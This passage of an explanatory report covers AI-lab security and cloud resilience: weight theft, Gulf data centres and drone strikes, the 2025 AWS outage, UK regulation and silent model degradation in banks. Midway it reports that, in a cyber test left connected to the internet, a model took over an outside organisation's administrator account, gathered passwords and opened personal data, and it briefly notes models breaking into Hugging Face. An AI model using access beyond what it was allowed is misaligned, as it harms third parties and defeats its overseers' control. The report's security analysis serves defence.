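| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues thought that protection against the strongest states would take much more investment over several years. One of their main recommendations was to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely watched systems. Anthropic's strategy for buying compute tends to spread the weights across more systems. It could keep its strongest models off the less secure sites, but then the orchestration software would have fewer places to send work.

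Confidential computing, the sealed-chip method that European cloud customers can use for their files, can also protect weights at sites that other companies run. The host's administrators, and a hacker who has taken over their accounts, see only scrambled data. The method doesn't protect against a flaw in the program that receives the key or a lab employee with legitimate access, and it is weak against someone who can open the server. In October 2025, academics broke Intel's and AMD's protections with a cheap device and showed that the stolen secrets also undermine the proofs that Nvidia's AI chips are running in protected mode. Each kind of chip also needs its own version of the protection, so weights that a lab runs on four kinds are only as safe as they are on the least protected one.

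A simpler defence uses the size of the weights. Anthropic said in May 2025, when it tightened security for its strongest models, that it was limiting how fast data can leave its systems. Its new standard aimed to stop criminal groups and most insiders but not the most capable states, which puts it around RAND's level 3. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, but Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, at one byte each, can serve as an example. The time to copy them out is

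t = 8W / (n × r)

where W is the size in bytes, n the number of sites the thief can draw from and r the limit on outgoing data at each site, in bits per second. With one site and a limit of 10 million bits per second, the theft takes 26 days, which gives the guards time to notice. The same limit leaves room for about 300 long answers a second, because text is tiny compared with weights. A thief inside ten sites could take a different tenth from each and finish in under three days. A limit like this works properly only if somebody watches all the hosts together.

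Anthropic disclosed in its 2026 IPO prospectus that it had delayed the first stage of training a new frontier model by more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. A month is a long delay for a company in this race, so the pause is decent evidence that Anthropic takes theft seriously. It also raises doubts about the security of the models Anthropic had already trained and was running on other companies' machines. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic expects theft attempts by states, by people who get jobs there under false identities, and by staff under pressure from outsiders.

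The prospectus also revealed that four models reached real computer systems while Anthropic and an outside partner were testing models' hacking skills. Anthropic had given instructions to disable web access, but an error left the test environment connected to the internet. The sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. One of the four, an early version working on an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to become an administrator on another organisation's system. It then collected more passwords, changed settings and opened someone's personal data.

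Anthropic told the affected organisations, suspended some of its cyber tests and paused its riskier training exercises. It found no evidence that the models tried to escape human oversight or worked together. That is reassuring about the models' motives but not about the safeguards, since nobody cut the connection for at least ten hours. OpenAI also paused some of its training in 2026, after its models broke into Hugging Face.

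RAND's levels rank attackers by their people, time and money. The model that took over the administrator account needed very little of any of these. A lab that rents machines from six or more companies has to assume that its own model, as well as an intruder, could find a password stored at any of those sites.

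## Data centres in the Gulf: power, political terms and physical risk

OpenAI's first data-centre site outside the United States is under construction in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The Gulf states offer labs electricity, land and money, and the US government decides who in those countries may have advanced chips. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three of Amazon's data centres in the region, and six months later Amazon said that it could not recover some customers' data.

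### Why build in the Gulf

A new American data centre can wait years for a grid connection. In the UAE, state-backed companies plan the power stations, the transmission lines and much of the demand together, which makes building faster. But the country has no large supply of idle electricity. It used about 173 terawatt-hours in 2025, of which data centres took about 3, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). A site that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours, almost three times as much as all the country's data centres did in 2025. Five such sites would use about 44, a quarter of the country's present consumption. To keep up, the UAE is building a gas-fired plant for data centres and a $6.1 billion solar and battery project that should supply one gigawatt day and night from 2027.

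The Gulf also has money to invest. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, raised $49 billion in July 2026, according to Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues in *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*. It already owns stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In November regional funds were reportedly discussing a further financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). A lab in a dispute with its data-centre landlord in Abu Dhabi might therefore also upset an important shareholder.

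The US government wanted the Gulf to build on American rather than Chinese technology. In return for Nvidia chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Saudi Arabia has not gone as far, and the Chinese company Huawei has run a cloud service there since 2023.

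### The Abu Dhabi campus

President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, unveiled the campus on 15 May 2025. It was planned to hold five gigawatts of data centres on 26 square kilometres, which would make it the largest AI site outside the United States. G42, an Emirati AI company, would build it, and American companies would help run it. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. The computing was reserved for "US hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies) and "approved cloud service providers", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

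The first phase is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

| Project | Planned capacity | Progress by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus | 5 GW | Nothing in service by late October; only the first phase under construction |
| Stargate UAE, the first phase | 1 GW | First 200 MW nearly finished and due by the end of the year |
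| Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company | More than 6 GW | Seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors |
| Amazon, in Saudi Arabia's first "AI Zone" | Up to 50 MW | Due by 2028 |

For comparison, all the data centres now running in the Middle East have a capacity of about one gigawatt.

OpenAI's commitment is less firm than the announcements suggested. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September that the company had still not signed a lease, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. OpenAI says it is making good progress. It signed several agreements in Abu Dhabi in early November, but they covered energy, investment and public services, so they are weak evidence about the lease.

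### Who may have the chips

A draft of the May 2025 deal let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year until at least 2027. G42 would get a fifth of them and American companies the rest, two people told Reuters, according to Malay Mail (2025). The first 200 megawatts at Abu Dhabi will probably power about 100,000 chips, or roughly two kilowatts per chip including cooling. At that rate, each year's quota would use about one gigawatt, and filling the whole campus would take five years' worth of chips. G42's share of each year's quota would use about 200 megawatts.

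The US government approved chip exports to the Gulf in steps. The first licences, in October 2025, covered only sites that American companies operate, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. In November the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 and Humain, each for the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements (Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025)). In July 2026 the department named the organisations in the UAE that no longer need a licence (the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026)).

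| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a licence | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | State-owned companies and contractors don't qualify |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Bans on particular uses and users still apply |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | Until 6 April 2027 | They must become US companies by then or apply to stay on the list |
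| Any other company | No | It can apply to join the list |

Every end user of the chips must also be on the list. The July rule contains no quota and no four-fifths share for American companies, so if that split still applies, it is under the separate agreement between the two governments.

Commerce has not explained how G42 could become a US company. It might have to move its headquarters, accept an American parent or change its shareholders. June Park, a political economist quoted in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026), expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep its status without restructuring. The deadline gives Washington a regular chance to ask for more. Missing it could stop G42 from adding chips but would not switch off those already installed. Humain has only a licence, which Washington can revoke for a particular product or user.

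### Smuggling, theft and China

Critics of the deal feared that the chips would end up in China, partly because G42 used to have ties to Huawei. The company has since cut them, but Abu Dhabi's state funds still invest in China. Some American officials also thought that the May accord lacked detailed security conditions and that Washington had got too little in return. At one point the plan was to approve only about 100,000 chips a year, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025). Maccioni reported that in October 2025 the two governments had still not finalised the campus deal, partly because of these worries.

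David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, replied that American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of the chips. The US Commerce Department also keeps an export control officer in the UAE, who works with local authorities against smuggling. Both arrangements are good safeguards against smuggling, since a company that runs its own machines will notice if some go missing.

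Safeguards against moving chips out of a data centre don't deal as well with customers who use the chips remotely. A Chinese company could rent time through an intermediary, and no machine would leave the building. The two governments promised stricter checks on customers' identities. Those checks matter because the US Commerce Department has advised in the past that remote use of cloud software is not an export, so it may not count someone who rents the chips as an end user. The same risk exists outside the Gulf, since an intermediary can also rent chips in Virginia.

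Theft of model weights is a stronger objection, because a thief who copies them leaves the originals in place. American companies may run the machines, but G42 and its data-centre company, Khazna, supply the building. Jesse Marks, who runs a research firm, said in a discussion of government data that whoever controls a data centre can in theory see what runs inside it. The sealed chips that hide data from a host give weak protection against someone who can open the server. If the host government itself wanted the weights, labs would face the kind of attacker that RAND's two highest security levels are designed for. Anthropic's 2025 standard aimed only for about the third of the five levels.

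The labs' best protection is probably that the UAE would risk its supply of chips if it were caught stealing from them. The labs can also keep their newest models off the site, but that would make the site less valuable to the UAE, whose government hopes to use the best models there.

Democratic lawmakers have asked whether an Abu Dhabi company's investment in the Trump family's cryptocurrency business influenced the chip approvals. The company, Aryam Investment 1, bought 49 per cent of the business, World Liberty Financial, for $500 million. The evidence is circumstantial, since the UAE's close military partnership with the United States could also explain the approvals. But the Democrats promised to investigate if they won Congress. They won it in November and will take control three months before G42's deadline.

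### What the drones hit

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, divides each cloud region into several availability zones, each a group of one or more data centres with its own buildings and power. The UAE region has three zones.

At about 4:30 p.m. on 1 March 2026, objects struck a data centre in one of AWS's UAE zones and started a fire. The fire department cut the power, including the generators, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon data centre in UAE confirms fire incident, services impacted*. By the next day, a second zone was also having problems. AWS then confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the UAE and that another had landed close to one in Bahrain. Iran had begun attacking Gulf states that host American forces after the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

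The outage disabled some basic cloud services, including rented servers, file storage and databases, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. The outage also disrupted some banks. AWS told customers to restore their systems from remote backups and to move out of the region.

| Date in 2026 | UAE | Bahrain |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 March | Two of three zones fail | One zone damaged |
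| April | Repairs still expected to take months | A second zone fails and the whole region goes offline |
| July | | Satellite images show damage at two Amazon sites after Iran claims missile strikes |
| 15 September | Data held only in one zone is lost; work continues on the other two | Data held only in this region is lost |
| Late October | Parts of the region still unavailable | Still offline; next update due in early 2027 |

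This had little to do with the number of computers destroyed. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* reports that an internal AWS document described 14 racks of servers out of action in the worst-hit building and five more affected. The building also had structural damage, water from the firefighting and failed cooling. Engineers had to work in a war zone while the Strait of Hormuz was closed to shipping and parts were slow to arrive.

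### Why the other zones didn't keep the service running

Zones protect well against ordinary faults. Many databases keep a copy in each of three zones and accept a change once two copies have recorded it, so they can lose a zone and carry on. If each zone is down 0.1 per cent of the time and the failures are independent, the share of time in which at least two are down is

3p²(1 − p) + p³, with p = 0.001

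That comes to about 0.000003, or a minute and a half of downtime a year. An attack could also knock out two zones together, and once in a hundred years is an optimistic guess for a region at war. At that rate, if repairs take 200 days, roughly the time between the first strike and AWS's September notice, attacks would add an average of two days of downtime a year, about 1,800 times as much as the independent faults.

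Amazon could not put the zones much further apart without slowing down customers' databases. Zones are typically within about 100 kilometres of each other, and light in a glass fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip between two zones takes a millisecond at most. A round trip to a data centre 5,000 kilometres away takes at least 50 milliseconds, and a busy database can't wait that long for every change. Distant copies therefore usually run slightly behind, and a customer that switches to one may lose the last few seconds or minutes of work.

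Keeping copies in several zones helped to save data in the UAE, where AWS gave up on recovering data only if customers had kept it in a single zone. In Bahrain the damage spanned several zones, and AWS said it "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026). A bank with copies in every zone in Bahrain but none elsewhere could have lost all its data.

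Most customers in Bahrain moved out in time because they had about a month between the first zone's failure and the second's, and AWS was urging them to leave. Careem, a Middle Eastern ride and delivery company, moved to another region overnight and reported full service the next day. Few organisations can move that fast without preparing for it.

### After the strikes

Gulf companies and their partners kept working on more than $100 billion of AI projects without any broad stoppage, though insurance costs rose sharply, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). An adviser to data-centre operators told Fattah and colleagues that local investors were undeterred, while foreign investors were split between going ahead and waiting.

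However, six people told Reuters in September that UAE officials were revising the plans for the campus, and four of them said that a network of data centres across the country would probably replace the single site. Officials were also considering underground halls, missile interceptors and, for military data, sites inside mountains. G42 said that work was going ahead as planned, and the first phase is due to continue with some added protection. An Emirati company is already planning fortified underground halls for a newer project, a 200-megawatt AI campus at Al Ain airport, according to Al Bayan's *«سينتكس» تخطط لمجمع ذكاء اصطناعي بسعة 200 ميجاواط في العين*.

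Spreading computing capacity across smaller sites means that one attack destroys less, but each site needs its own grid connection, backup power and cooling. Smaller sites can answer users' questions well, but large training runs work best with the chips close together.

The American conditions probably add to the danger. Keeping most of the chips under American operators reassures Washington, but Iran picks targets partly by their links to the United States. Its Revolutionary Guard said it had struck an Amazon data centre in Bahrain for helping American military intelligence. In late March it published a list of 18 possible targets, including American technology companies and G42. In April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, which stands near an air base that hosts American troops. A hospital that rents computing in a data centre with American links shares the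 risk, whatever it uses the machines for.

If a missile hit Stargate UAE, OpenAI would lose capacity but still have copies of its weights in America. The Emirati government could lose much more. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that the finished first phase could connect every government agency in the country to the most advanced models. After a strike, agencies that had come to rely on the site would need another one with enough chips, and permission to send their data there.

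Marks points out that a state running its own machines can't shift its work abroad as easily as Amazon can. One remedy is a "digital embassy", a data centre in a friendly country that runs under the owner's laws. Estonia keeps copies of its main government databases in Luxembourg, whose officials need Estonian approval to enter the room where they are stored. The host has to accept data it can't inspect. No Gulf state has yet made such an arrangement.

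## The Amazon outage of October 2025: one fault and the services that relied on it

In October 2025 Amazon's Northern Virginia region, which InfoQ (2025) calls its most popular, failed for most of a day because of a timing error in the software that keeps one database's address up to date. The outage involved no physical damage, unlike the drone strikes of March 2026, which wrecked buildings at Amazon's Gulf data centres.

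### An empty address record

DynamoDB is a database service used by customers' programs and many of Amazon's own services. Programs find it by name, and the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book, turns that name into the numeric addresses of machines that can take the request. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records in each region, and software updates them constantly as machines come and go. One program, the Planner, writes plans that list which machines each name should point to. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. Each copy runs in a separate availability zone so that losing one zone doesn't stop the updates.

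AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* region explains how two Enactors collided just before midnight Pacific time on 19 October 2025, which was Monday morning in Europe:

1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, which was true at the time. It then got stuck retrying its updates to several addresses.
2. The Planner kept writing newer plans, and the second Enactor quickly applied one of the latest to every address.
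3. The second Enactor then started its usual clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. At the same moment, the first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main address in the region and wrote its old plan over the new one. It didn't repeat its check.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which removed every address from the record. This also left the system in a state in which no Enactor could apply a new plan.

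From 11:48 p.m., DynamoDB's domain name did not resolve to any IP address. Engineers took 50 minutes to trace the problem to DNS and had restored all the records by 2:25 a.m.

Amazon ran three Enactors so that one failure couldn't stop the updates, but running more than one also made it possible for two to collide, as they did in this fault.

### Eleven more hours

Customers could reach the database again by 2:40 a.m., but the outage lasted until 2:20 p.m. About four-fifths of it came after Amazon had repaired the original fault.

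| What failed, or worked unreliably | From (Pacific time) | Until | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections to DynamoDB | 11:48 p.m. | 2:40 a.m. | 2 h 52 min |
| Starting new rented servers | 11:48 p.m. | 1:50 p.m. | 14 h 2 min |
| Lambda, which runs small programs on demand | 11:51 p.m. | 2:15 p.m. | 14 h 24 min |
| Some load balancers, which spread traffic over servers | 5:30 a.m. | 2:09 p.m. | 8 h 39 min |
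| Some Redshift data warehouses | 11:47 p.m. | 4:05 a.m. on 21 October | 28 h 18 min |

The system that manages Amazon's physical servers holds a "lease" on each one, which it renews every few minutes using the DynamoDB database. While the database was down, the leases gradually ran out, and Amazon can't start a customer's new server on a machine without a lease. When the database came back, the system tried to renew a huge number of leases at once. The renewals took so long that they timed out and went back into the queue, so the system made no progress. Amazon had no set procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. its engineers began to hold back incoming work and restart the machines that run the system, and by 5:28 every lease was in place.

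New servers then started without working network connections, because the system that sets those up had a backlog. Load balancers regularly test the servers behind them and stop using any that fail, so they dropped the new servers and took them back when the next test succeeded. The extra testing overloaded the testing system, and some customers lost healthy capacity as well. Engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m.

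Servers that were already running kept running throughout. The outage was much worse for customers who needed to start new servers to meet demand or replace something that had broken. A recovery plan that began by starting new servers in the same region would have failed.

AWS does not name the customers affected by the outage. The AI search company Perplexity, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the trading app Robinhood all blamed Amazon for their outages that day. In Britain, Lloyds Bank, Bank of Scotland and the tax authority's website had problems.

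### Why customers in other regions failed too

Some British companies keep part of their systems in Virginia, but customers who kept nothing there had trouble too. For about an hour and a half, some of them could not sign in to Amazon's management website from other regions because their login went through Northern Virginia. A customer who had prepared a second region might have been unable to sign in and switch to it by hand.

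Redshift customers in every region had a similar problem. A defect made Redshift look up users' groups through a service in Virginia, so anyone who logged in with one of Amazon's standard user accounts couldn't run queries. Customers whose accounts existed only inside Redshift were unaffected.

The support centre moved to another region, as Amazon had designed it to. But a system that holds account details was returning invalid responses, which blocked legitimate customers from opening support cases. Amazon had planned for that system to stop responding, but not for it to return invalid responses.

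Preparation helped customers who kept live copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions. They could keep using those copies, though there were long delays in syncing changes to and from Virginia.

In the opening section's example of two model services in one cloud region, the buyer could have found the overlap by asking each supplier where its machines were. The Redshift customers would have got a correct answer to that question and still lost access. A buyer also has to ask where sign-in, billing and support run, and what the supplier's own suppliers use. The supplier may not know, and the most reliable way to find out is probably to cut off one region in a test and see what stops.

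### The outages of 2026

The closest repeat of Amazon's fault happened in February 2026 at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites. As at Amazon, an automatic clean-up deleted addresses that were in use. According to *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026), the clean-up job treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything. It withdrew about 1,100 blocks of internet addresses that customers had brought to Cloudflare, and the disruption lasted six hours.

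Google's outage on 20 October 2026, a year to the day after Amazon's, had a different cause. An underground cable fault cut the main electricity supply to one of Google's three London zones. Batteries took over, but the generators never got the signal to start, and the halls lost power when the batteries ran out. Google Cloud found that the controller checked for voltage on the grid side of the breakers but not whether the breakers were open. It could therefore detect voltage even when no grid power was reaching the building.

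Google Cloud put the disruption at just over six hours. ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained* reports that customers of the online bank Revolut couldn't pay by card or withdraw cash for several hours, that Lloyds and HSBC customers had trouble logging in, and that the video system for court hearings in England and Wales failed.

A bank that ran fully in all three zones should have been able to carry on, so Revolut probably relied on the failed zone for something essential. Neely (2026) points out in *Revolut and the Google Cloud outage* that Monzo, another British online bank, has built a completely separate backup bank for such a failure. Scott Dawson, who runs the payments company DECTA, told ITPro that banks should find out whether their backup supplier uses the same Google infrastructure as their main one.

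During Microsoft's outage of November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had trouble with their Microsoft connectors, the links through which a model reads a customer's email and files, according to Khaleej Times' *Can businesses rely on cloud services after Microsoft's global outage?* (2026). An agency that had bought both ChatGPT and Claude to avoid depending on one lab could still have asked either one a general question, but might well have found that neither could read its mail.

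### Britain's rules for critical third parties

Banks have long had to answer to regulators for the suppliers they use, but the regulators had no direct power over the suppliers. A 2023 British law lets the Treasury designate a company as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the financial system. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) then oversee the company together. They can demand information, assess how well its services would survive a disruption, and make and enforce rules for it. The company has to manage the risks to its critical services and tell regulators and customers promptly about major incidents. Banks stay responsible for their own backup plans.

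The rules took effect on 1 January 2025 but apply only to designated companies, and none had been designated when Amazon's region failed that October. Six months later Meg Hillier, who chairs Parliament's Treasury Committee, complained that the powers were "sitting unused" (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered the European or British arms of Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). The Treasury added five more companies on 17 November, including BlackRock and Bloomberg (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026).

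None of the nine is a specialist AI lab, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to models through their clouds. The regime might therefore cover a bank's use of Claude on Amazon's cloud, if regulators count that as a critical service, but it wouldn't cover the bank's direct contract with Anthropic. According to UK Finance, the banks' trade association, the Bank has said it also expects other important technology suppliers to be resilient. But the Bank has no direct power over a supplier that the Treasury hasn't designated.

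Google's London outage was the regime's first major test, three months after designation. Google had to report it, the regulators asked for more information, and the Treasury Committee wrote to the regulators about their response. That is a sensible start, although outsiders can't easily tell whether anything else has come of it. The regime covers only services to finance, so it doesn't protect the courts that lost video hearings in the same outage.

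### The Bank of England on model providers

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, warned in April 2025 that a concentrated supply of models and infrastructure could become a systemic risk. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026 stated that advances in frontier AI were already tying financial firms more closely together "through common technologies and providers". The Bank also said that the Google and Microsoft outages showed why financial firms should avoid relying on a single provider of critical software, according to Milliken and Seers in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

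Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 86 per cent of the 196 financial firms surveyed by the Bank of England and the FCA use AI. The three largest model providers account for 54 per cent of the firms' relationships with model providers, and the three largest cloud and computing providers account for 79 per cent of those with cloud and computing providers.

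These shares put an upper limit on the effective number of suppliers, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. If the top three model providers split their 54 per cent evenly and everyone else were tiny, the sum would be 3 × 0.18² ≈ 0.097, which gives about 10 providers. The same calculation for cloud gives 4.8. The true numbers are lower. The survey counts relationships, so a bank's small trial with one lab counts the same as its main contract with another. Only a minority of firms had tested their plans for leaving a supplier.

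### When a model is running and wrong

Regulators ask banks to set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, meaning the most disruption they could accept, which banks usually express as a length of time. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that this measure misses the typical failure of an AI model. Unlike an ordinary outsourced service, which is either up or down, a model can keep answering promptly and in the right format while its answers get worse, perhaps because the provider has changed the model or the bank's customers have changed. Shelby gives the example of a "continuously available and continuously wrong" service in which a model that scores loan applications slowly becomes less accurate as the bank moves into a new market, without triggering an alarm.

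If many banks use the same model, one bad change can reach all of them at once. Everyone could see the problem when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers in July 2024. But a model could start approving slightly too many bad loans at all of these banks and continue for months, and each bank might look for the cause in its own customers.

Shelby gives no data for the argument and slightly overstates the contrast with ordinary services. Amazon's support centre, for example, locked people out because a conventional system gave wrong answers while it was running. Anthropic's three faults of summer 2025 partly support the argument. Claude was running and wrong for weeks, but only on some requests and mostly on Anthropic's own service, so it wasn't wrong for everyone at once. The damage a wrong model can do in finance is also limited for now. According to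 Lewis Silkin, most of the AI agents that firms have deployed only make recommendations, and just 2 per cent of firms have given agents broad autonomy.

The argument is stronger on how long a silent failure can last. Suppose a bank's model normally gets 5 per cent of cases wrong, and an update raises this to 8 per cent. If the bank accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, its staff must check about 380 answers to have a four-in-five chance of noticing the change. At 20 answers a day, that takes 19 days. Twenty banks using the model for similar work could check that many in a day by pooling their results, which is a good reason for a regulator to collect the results.

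Shelby proposes that banks set a tolerance for wrong answers as well as for downtime, and regularly test models on cases whose answers they know. Shelby acknowledges that this is harder when the bank reaches the model over a network and the provider can change the version without notice. Banks would also need a fallback. A bank that replaces its fraud-detection rules with a model and then scraps the rules has none, even if its plan lists one. Shelby says human oversight is not a fallback either if the bank no longer has enough staff who can do the work without the model.

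### Do large providers fail less often?

Amazon's report set off a debate among engineers about whether to leave the public cloud. Those in favour of staying argue that a bank or ministry running its own machines would have more failures and fewer people to fix them. Amazon's figures give this argument some support. If the October outage was a customer's only one that year and affected it for the full 14 and a half hours, its systems still worked 99.83 per cent of the time. For a customer who needed only DynamoDB, the figure was 99.97 per cent. Many organisations would struggle to match either figure with in-house systems.

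Networks that organisations run themselves also fail badly. In the days after Microsoft's outage, a routine router replacement at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide halt to US flight departures in 25 years. A hardware bug in a JPMorgan Chase data centre then delayed payments at several banks, according to CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026).

However, the big providers' record may be getting worse. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* reports a count by the software company Control Plane of 62 major outages at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare since January 2020, 18 of them between January and 10 November 2026. The 2026 rate is about 21 a year, compared with about seven a year before. But trackers may have become better at spotting outages, and the providers now run many more services that can fail. The count also can't be used to compare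 the providers with organisations that run their own machines, because those organisations seldom publish reports like Amazon's.

Moving to the cloud can make each customer's systems more reliable and still leave customers as a group worse off. Suppose 100 banks run their own systems, and each is down for 20 hours a year at random times. They all move to one cloud region that is down for five hours a year, which cuts each bank's downtime by three-quarters. But all 100 banks are now down together for those five hours. Before the move, five or more were down together for about two minutes a year, and a customer locked out of one bank could nearly always pay from an account at another.

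A bank can avoid a shared five-hour outage by keeping a second system elsewhere, as Monzo does. The payments company Form3, one of the nine designated suppliers, runs on several clouds at once for the same reason. But a bank with a second system has to build and maintain much of its system twice. It pays the whole cost, while part of the benefit goes to everyone else who relies on payments, so banks left to themselves will probably build too few backups.
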